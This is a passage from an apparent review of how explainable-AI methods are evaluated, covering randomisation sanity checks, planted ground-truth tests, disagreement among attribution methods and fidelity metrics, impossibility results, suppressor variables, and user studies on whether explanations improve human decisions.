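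Changing the 40 in the loan formula to 0 would lower the applicant's Shapley values for A and C from 20 to 0, so the method would pass. A program would fail if it ignored the formula and gave one point to each feature the applicant has.

Adebayo and colleagues tested the ImageNet network Inception v3 and smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Starting at the output layer and working down, they replaced the weights with random numbers. In a separate experiment, they randomised only one layer at a time. They compared heatmaps by the rank order of the pixels and by two measures of image similarity. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

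Gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the heatmaps from GradCAM and Guided Backprop together, failed. Guided Backprop's heatmaps for an X-ray of a child's hand were nearly the same whether the network had learned to estimate bone age or had entirely random weights. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. When pixels were ranked by the size of their attributions alone, the heatmaps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

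### The dispute over the randomisation test

Everyone in the dispute accepts that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but they disagree about what passing or failing the test shows.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail a sanity check because of the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a heatmap that marks the digit is right for the trained network, but a network with random weights may produce one too. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both marked the relevant object, and their heatmaps differed from those of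 a random network. The evidence is mainly example heatmaps, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging by eye. But the right object was known in these examples, so the comparison is more informative than looking for maps that seem reasonable.

Guided Backprop does badly on tests that randomize a network's weights. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that it clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and measured the effect on the network.

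Their first reason is that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random heatmaps have nothing in common. Gradients are often noisy, which may be partly why they pass. Their second reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in the background, no later layer can respond to it either, and a correct heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. In ResNet-34, the outputs before and after randomising a layer could be strongly correlated, so a correct explanation should have stayed similar.

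These arguments make the test a poor way to rank methods. They are a weaker defence of a method whose heatmap persists when *every* weight is random, as in the X-ray example, although the objection about the task could still apply there. Passing the test is also weak evidence of fidelity, since a program that outputs random numbers would pass.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. Dembinsky and colleagues describe variants that average the explanation over noisy copies of the input to make the comparison more stable. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary check while citing its shortcomings. The heatmaps from one method, SplitLRP, barely changed after the last three layers of an image network were randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a randomisation check among the things to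 report, along with at least one removal or infidelity score and one measure of stability.

The choice of similarity measure remains a problem because it can change the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), randomizing an image model's weights seemed to barely affect its built-in heatmap, with a cosine similarity of 0.963 out of a possible 1. But only 10.9% of the most important tenth of the picture stayed the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high between smooth heatmaps with no negative values, even when their peaks are in different places.

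### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid most of these indirect tests by building a case in which they already know how the model reaches its output. Zheng and colleagues warn that some datasets supply "correct" explanations written by people, which show how a person would classify the case but not necessarily how the network did.

One approach is to treat a readable model as a black box, as with the loan model. Stefanowski describes such an experiment by Guidotti. As the number of features grew, methods that return rules failed to recover all the features in the true rules, and feature attributions missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights. This test suits methods that use only inputs and outputs, since a set of rules has no gradients or layers to examine.

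Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead train real networks on artificial data. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as a beak, a tail and wings. The training pictures include birds with parts missing, so removing a wing doesn't create an unfamiliar input. The correct importance of part j is

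gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

They turned the birds into black silhouettes, and then turned each outline into a time series. For tables, they used three features with 100 steps each and defined importance as the effect of lowering a feature by one step. They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. The scores below measure the overlap between the explanation and the correct importance, and 1 is perfect:

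| Data | Overlap with the planted answer |
|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Gradient 0.38; RISE and Kernel SHAP 0.34; LIME 0.29 |
| Time series | RISE 0.52; LIME 0.44; T-SHAP 0.42 or 0.39, depending on the version; Kernel SHAP 0.01 |
| Tables | Gradient 0.98; LORE 0.78; Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT 0.64; Kernel SHAP 0.60; LIME 0.56 |

RISE hides random parts of the input, T-SHAP calculates Shapley values for stretches of time, and LORE derives rules from generated examples. No method did well on all the data it was tested on. On the silhouettes, the top methods' scores varied too much between pictures to rank them reliably. LIME came last there, but it was the best at separating relevant areas from irrelevant ones, probably because its software first divides the picture into regions, which keeps the bird separate from the background. Kernel SHAP's failure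 on time series may be due to its settings, since it treated each of up to 1,251 moments as a separate feature.

Gradient's near-perfect score on tables needs the most caution. The planted answer is the effect of a change of one step in a hundred, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP score lower because they measure the difference from a baseline instead.

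The same would happen on the loan model if the planted answer were the effect of removing each feature. The right attributions would be 40, 30 and 40, and the exact Shapley values would have an overlap of only 0.84 with them after both lists were scaled to add up to 1. Guidotti's finding that methods missed relevant features is harder to explain by a difference in definitions, because most definitions of importance give some credit to a feature that the rule uses.

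## Can fidelity scores be trusted?

People can trust a fidelity score to measure what its formula defines, such as how quickly the model's output falls when the top-ranked features are removed. They can't safely use it to find the one correct explanation, because different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and different scores rate different methods highest. Some of the conflict comes from poor approximations, but much of it would remain if every calculation were exact.

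### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They minded if two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if the attributions differed in size, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output.

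Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest compares the top k features of two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order whichever features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, and rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

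For the successful loan applicant, Shapley values rank low debt above the other two features, and removal values rank it below them. The rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible, although both lists describe the formula correctly. These measures can therefore show that two explanations differ, but not that either is wrong.

The experiments compared six methods on real data. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit records with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. With photographs, the result depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated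 Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.)

Differences in what the methods measure explain part of the pattern. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The other two methods also depend on how far each feature is from a baseline, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking.

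Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how new it was. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that favors plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested measuring fidelity.

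Counterfactual explanations, like feature attributions, can disagree. Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods for generating them can recommend quite different changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies a separate kind of disagreement, between SHAP explanations of different kinds of model that make the same predictions. In that case both explanations may be right, because each describes a different model.

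Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control how much the methods disagree about a model while training it. This may spare users some confusion, but if a model was trained to make the methods agree, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

### Disagreement between scores

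The obvious way to choose between conflicting explanations is to compare their fidelity scores. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested how well this works by applying 20 metrics to 17 methods on images, three-dimensional scans and three-dimensional shapes. Eleven of the metrics measured fidelity, and the others measured stability or simplicity. The following ranks are for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

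| Method | Pixel flipping | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP attention | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

LRP attention adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Pixel flipping, like deletion, removes the top-ranked pixels first. A researcher who reported only ROAD would recommend LRP attention and reject LRP, while one who reported only sufficiency would recommend LRP and reject LRP attention.

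Klein and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are by testing whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method varied less than random ranks would. For Occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, they did in only about 27% of cases on images. The ranks were consistent much more often for Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. By this standard, Expected Gradients did consistently well on fidelity and stability. The recommendation makes it harder to pick a metric just because it favors a particular method, but an average rank still counts closely related metrics, such as pixel flipping and deletion, separately. Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. The three simplicity metrics agreed almost perfectly, yet Klein and colleagues distrust them because these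 metrics treat every pixel separately and so rate a compact highlighted region as complex.

A method's rank can also depend on the type of data. LIME came last on five of the eleven fidelity metrics for images but had the best average rank for three-dimensional shapes. A lender whose data is a table of applicants can't infer much from either result.

Other comparisons have also found that fidelity metrics conflict. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular ones correlate only weakly, and that some depend strongly on settings whose effects their inventors had not documented. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, one fidelity metric correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, but infidelity and a monotonicity metric did not correlate with the rest. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation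 of Explainability Methods* (2023), Stassin, Englebert and colleagues found conflicts too, but some pairs of the 14 metrics they compared gave such similar results that using both may be redundant.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* traces the conflicts to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. The last choice alone can reverse a ranking. When software removes random sets of the loan applicant's features, the Shapley values have a better infidelity score than the removal values, because infidelity averages squared errors, which gives large errors more weight. But the removal values rank higher on the number of exact predictions, with six of the eight possible sets exactly right against four for the Shapley values. A lender who needs exact answers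 as often as possible should prefer the removal values, and one who wants to avoid large errors should prefer the Shapley values.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that holds even if the software calculates every attribution exactly. It applies to methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
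- **Linear:** if a model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns a model's behaviour near one input. For example, a user may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The user sees the attributions and applies some rule to decide between the two answers. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. They also assume that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that behave in a given way near the input and follow a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition. The result is that for every possible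 rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule is meant to detect a falling score, sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models in which the score falls, that the rule correctly identifies the fall. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models in which the score rises, that it correctly identifies the rise. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination than flipping a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

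A feature can receive the same attribution in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose income is the only feature, with a value of 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. One model's score is 10 + 40 × income. Another's rises from 10 at the baseline to 70 at an income of 0.8, then falls in a straight line through 50 at an income of 1. Both models score the applicant 50 and the baseline 10. A complete method's attributions must add up to that difference, so it gives income 40 points in both models. Yet slightly more income would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second. Changing a model's score at the baseline, while keeping its behaviour near the applicant the same, could give income any attribution at all. If the method is also linear, the argument extends to models with more features.

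The theorem considers the worst case, and training may rarely produce a model like the second one, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of very simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient. For between a quarter and a half of these curves, the attribution had the wrong sign. The team then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

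These experiments mostly show what happens when people use SHAP for something it doesn't measure. They tested the effect of changing a feature by up to a tenth of its range, whereas SHAP compares the case with a whole set of others. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite a real example of this mistake, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

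The theorem leaves a simple alternative for anyone who can state the question in advance, which is to run the model on the relevant inputs. To find out whether a missed payment would cost the applicant the loan, the lender changes that feature, gets a score of 40 and has the answer. For a continuous feature, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing n random values within a range δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

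1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of finding it. The cost rises steeply with the number of features, however. For ten features together, such as the pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that separate attributions cannot represent very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the loan model, steady income and no missed payments could get 40 points as a group, and low debt could get 30. If the group gets its points only when both features are present, this reproduces all eight scores, which no list of separate attributions can do.

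### Suppressor variables and the meaning of "correct"

According to Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the underlying problem is that the field has no formal definition of a correct explanation. They point out that the paper introducing LIME never specifies which features LIME ought to highlight, so in effect the algorithm defines importance as whatever it returns. Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature that says nothing about the target by itself but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose that

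x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

where y is the quantity to predict and d is an unrelated disturbance. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, although someone who knew only x₂ would know nothing about y. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading.

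If y is 3 and d is 2, then x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 2. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 5 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. Using conditional expectations in SHAP changes these scores but doesn't solve the problem. If y and d are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, x₁ gets 2.75 and x₂ gets 0.25, so the suppressor, x₂, now seems to raise the output slightly.

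Fidelity tests can't detect this problem, because they give higher scores to methods that credit x₂. Replacing x₂ with its average makes the model return y + d, so its accuracy falls. Retraining the model without x₂ doesn't help, since a linear model with only x₁ would explain just half the variation in y. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a separate requirement, the *statistical association property*, under which a feature should get a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the target. They consider this necessary for debugging models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions.

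Whether the weight on x₂ is an error depends on what someone concludes from it. It correctly describes the model, because changing x₂ alone changes the output. An engineer deciding whether to disconnect the sensor that measures d needs to know this, and an attribution of zero would be harmful. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that a suppressor does become informative about the target once the other feature is known. But a doctor who concluded that age affects the disease would be wrong. And if d changed in the real world, x₁ and x₂ would change together and the output would stay the same.

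The requirement therefore seems right for scientific discovery but too strict for some kinds of debugging. Haufe and colleagues' warning about fairness audits is harder to dismiss. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be correcting a sex-related distortion in another feature, and the attribution alone can't show which. Glass-box models have the same problem, since it arises even in x₁ − x₂, which is about as readable as a model can be.

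*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about Shapley values. It argues that the right way to fill in absent features depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data, and shows that different versions work better for credit risk and for biological discovery. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that both versions have drawbacks: one requires a further model of how the features are related, and the other runs the model on unrealistic inputs.

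Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI* calls the effect hard to estimate and recommends running simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. Haufe and colleagues also describe a method called Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to one feature at a time and correctly assigns x₂ no importance. Pattern measures association, so it would be the wrong tool for the engineer with the sensor.

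### Is a causal model the missing answer?

Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that explanations do have a ground truth, contrary to the common view, and that it is a causal model. A causal model is a set of equations that specify how each variable results from its causes, together with the probabilities of outside influences. Karimi divides the questions people ask into six types, two each about the data, the AI model and its decisions, and states in two theorems that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary for answering all six.

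The proofs establish less than this suggests. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so having that model is unsurprisingly sufficient. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which directly implies that a wrong model gets at least one answer wrong. Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that the theorems define a "normative ideal", like the best possible classifier in statistics, which people can approximate but rarely obtain. That is a reasonable use for a definition, but it isn't evidence that the definition is right. Also, even if answering all six questions requires the whole causal model, answering any one of them may not.

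The loan model is a useful test because its causal workings are fully known, so anyone can set a feature to any value and calculate the resulting score. Yet removal values and Shapley values rank the features in opposite orders, and both follow correctly from the formula. Knowing the model's causal workings completely doesn't determine which summary the applicant should get. The lender can also know that a missed payment lowers this applicant's score by 40 points without knowing why people miss payments.

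Karimi's argument is much stronger for questions about the world. Knowing that d affects both x₁ and x₂ explains the weight on the suppressor, and advice to rejected applicants also has to account for causal links between features. But the causal model is hardest to obtain in these cases. Karimi acknowledges that several causal models can fit the same data equally well and that unmeasured causes can mislead the search for the right one. Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns or anomalies.

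### Making the scores more useful

Most of these problems become easier if researchers state the question before choosing a method, but few do. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. In their survey, 44.1% of respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Haufe and colleagues recommend that researchers first find out what users need to know, then define it formally, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve secondary qualities such as stability.

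Researchers should also check how good a score would look by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, proposes a formal test. The researcher randomises the model many times, for example by replacing its weights, explains each version and scores how well the explanation fits. The probability of a score this good arising by chance is then

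p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random models)

If 4 out of 99 random models do at least as well as the trained one, p is 0.05. A small p is evidence that the explanation reflects something the model learned, but the explanation may still be wrong about what that is. Stassin and colleagues test the metrics in a similar way, by scoring three dummy methods, such as random heatmaps, alongside serious ones. A metric that ranks a random heatmap above a serious method needs investigating before anyone relies on it.

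*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that every new metric come with a standard form. The metric's developers would state which property it measures, what it assumes, when it fails, how a method could score well without being better, and which metric should take priority if two conflict. The paper's completed example, for deletion curves, lists weaknesses including unnatural-looking inputs and correlated features. If deletion and insertion conflict, it recommends trusting deletion when an auditor needs to know which features the model needs to make its prediction.

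Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the form wouldn't settle which properties matter. It also relies on authors to report weaknesses in their own work. The form needs a field stating whether a higher or lower score is better, because the completed example treats a high deletion score as good, although a smaller area under a deletion curve is normally better. Even a careful form is of limited use when the model's owner has something to hide, because a developer can build a model to give misleading explanations.

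## Do explanations help people?

Few researchers have tested whether explanations help people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user interview" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those tested a method on people, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that mention a user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at 7%.

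Counts based on the papers' full content are less extreme. Nauta and colleagues found that about one paper in five involved users. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 56% claimed to test fidelity, but only 11% included a user study. Their figures are approximate because a language model extracted them, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of the 25 they checked. The analysis also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

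In the same team's survey of researchers and practitioners, only 11.8% had evaluated their explanations with a user study, and 23.5% had either not checked fidelity or assumed it. Yet 76.5% said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

The studies that do involve people are often weak. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers didn't report the number of participants, and that many recruited students to judge tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some only asked participants whether an explanation was "explainable", or had them choose between it and an obviously worse one. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed 42 studies with medical practitioners. Few tested whether their results were statistically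 significant, and many assessed a method without comparing it with anything.

An evaluation can be called "human-centered" without involving new participants. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) compares a fidelity score with existing human ratings of words and annotations of photographs. Agreement with these ratings and annotations is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it would help anyone.

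### What a sound study needs

To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare people who receive it with people who receive the same AI recommendation without it. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the recommendation. They also need to know how well people and the AI each perform alone. The task should have answers that researchers can check, because people may like an explanation that makes no difference to their work.

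Researchers should also report separate results for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Ideally, people would follow the right recommendations and overrule the wrong ones. Following a wrong recommendation is called over-reliance.

Suppose loan officers have to predict whether each of 100 applicants will repay, and an AI system predicts 80 of them correctly. In this invented example, the numbers of correct predictions are:

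| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 54 | 11 | 65 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Officers with recommendations | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Officers with recommendations and explanations | 74 | 4 | 78 |

Explanations raise the officers' total from 76 to 78, so a study that compared only the last two groups would report a success. But the lender would do better still by using the AI without the officers. The explanations also halved the number of AI errors that the officers corrected. The total rose only because the AI was right so often:

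change in accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × l

Here a is the AI's accuracy, g is the officers' gain in accuracy when the AI is right, and l is their loss when it is wrong. The gain is 7.5 percentage points (from 68 to 74 out of 80) and the loss is 20 points (from 8 to 4 out of 20), so explanations raise the officers' accuracy by 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 20 = 2 points. If the AI were right only 60% of the time and the officers behaved the same way, explanations would lower their accuracy by 3.5 points. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 73% of the time. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make explanations look helpful even if they mostly make people follow the AI more often, whether or not it is right.

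*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which people worked with an AI that explained its outputs. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

### Can people predict the model better?

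Asking people to predict a model's output is a direct test of whether they understand it, but the explanation may give away the answer. LIME's display, for instance, can include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others. (This is Mohit Bansal, while the study of teams is by Gagan Bansal.)

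The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, studied the original 16 again with explanations, and then repeated the test. The researchers balanced the cases the model got right with those it got wrong, so that participants couldn't do well by guessing the true answer. In a second kind of test, participants saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version.

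The study covered five methods on two datasets, film reviews and income records. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, from an average of about 71%. A method based on prototypes raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points. No other method had a clear effect. These two results need some caution, because the researchers reported 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. Everyone also took the test without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits.

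Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a much larger sample of 1,150 people and put different people in each group, which rules out practice as an explanation. Participants studied photographs with a network's labels, either with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its labels for new photographs without seeing any heatmaps. The usefulness score is

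usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

averaged over several amounts of training, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped. One group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph and had nothing to do with the network. This controls for the possibility that any highlighting helps.

In the first of three tasks, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, it classified leaves in a way that non-experts find hard to work out. The third used ordinary photographs from ImageNet, half of which the network had misclassified.

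| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM was the best method for huskies and wolves but the worst of the six tested on ImageNet, where none of them helped. A likely reason is that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there. Location is enough when the network relies on snow in the background, which anyone can recognise. It is much less useful when the heatmap marks the dog's head and the network has still given the wrong breed. Colin and colleagues found that the difficulty of identifying *what* drove the output predicted failure better than fidelity scores did.

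Glass-box models don't automatically pass this kind of test either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. All four versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, even though they had complete information about the model.

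### Do people make better decisions?

Being able to predict a model's output is useful mainly if it helps people decide when to follow the model, and in the apartment experiments it didn't. For ordinary apartments, people who had any version of the model made better estimates than people who had none, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. People followed the simpler model, with its weights shown, no more closely than the eight-feature black box.

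The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. Participants who saw the model's weights had the information to notice this, but they corrected the price less than participants with a black box did. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

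Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when neither the person nor the AI is clearly better. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI's accuracy was 84% at judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and 65% on law school admission test questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each group completed the task. They paid a bonus for high accuracy, which participants in the review tasks couldn't earn by copying the AI.

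For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, they reached 89%, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding highlighted words from LIME gave 88%, not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, people also did best when working with the AI, and explanations again brought no reliable improvement. Even highlights chosen by a human expert made no significant difference on the review tasks.

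Although the totals did not change, for beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented loan example. For book reviews, however, explanations seemed to improve accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, so seeing them may have taught participants to be sceptical.

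A more recent experiment used tasks closer to professional work. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases concerned card fraud, credit, income and risks in pregnancy. Reviewers saw a risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent features, and displayed them all in the same way.

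None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made reviewers more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but barely changed the odds of a correct decision (an odds ratio of 0.99). Reviewers were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth, and explanations didn't change that.

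Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret this as a severe risk of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output. Confidence is only indirect evidence of this bias, since people can be overconfident without following more wrong recommendations. The accuracy estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Still, if a bank added these explanations to reassure its regulator, its analysts could end up making the same mistakes with more confidence.

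*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on measured understanding and on trust. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader meta-analysis of AI assistance with or without explanations, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

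### Do easier tests predict usefulness?

Since good experiments are expensive, researchers often rely on simpler tasks, users' opinions or fidelity metrics. All three can favour the wrong explanation.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real decision. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In a separate experiment on the real decision, people gave their own answer with the AI's help. Some explanations showed four similar meals with known fat content, and others listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

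In the proxy task, participants trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In the real task, they trusted and preferred lists of ingredients, but they were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. The proxy task therefore failed to predict which explanations people would prefer in the real task, and their preferences there did not match what helped them most. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it.

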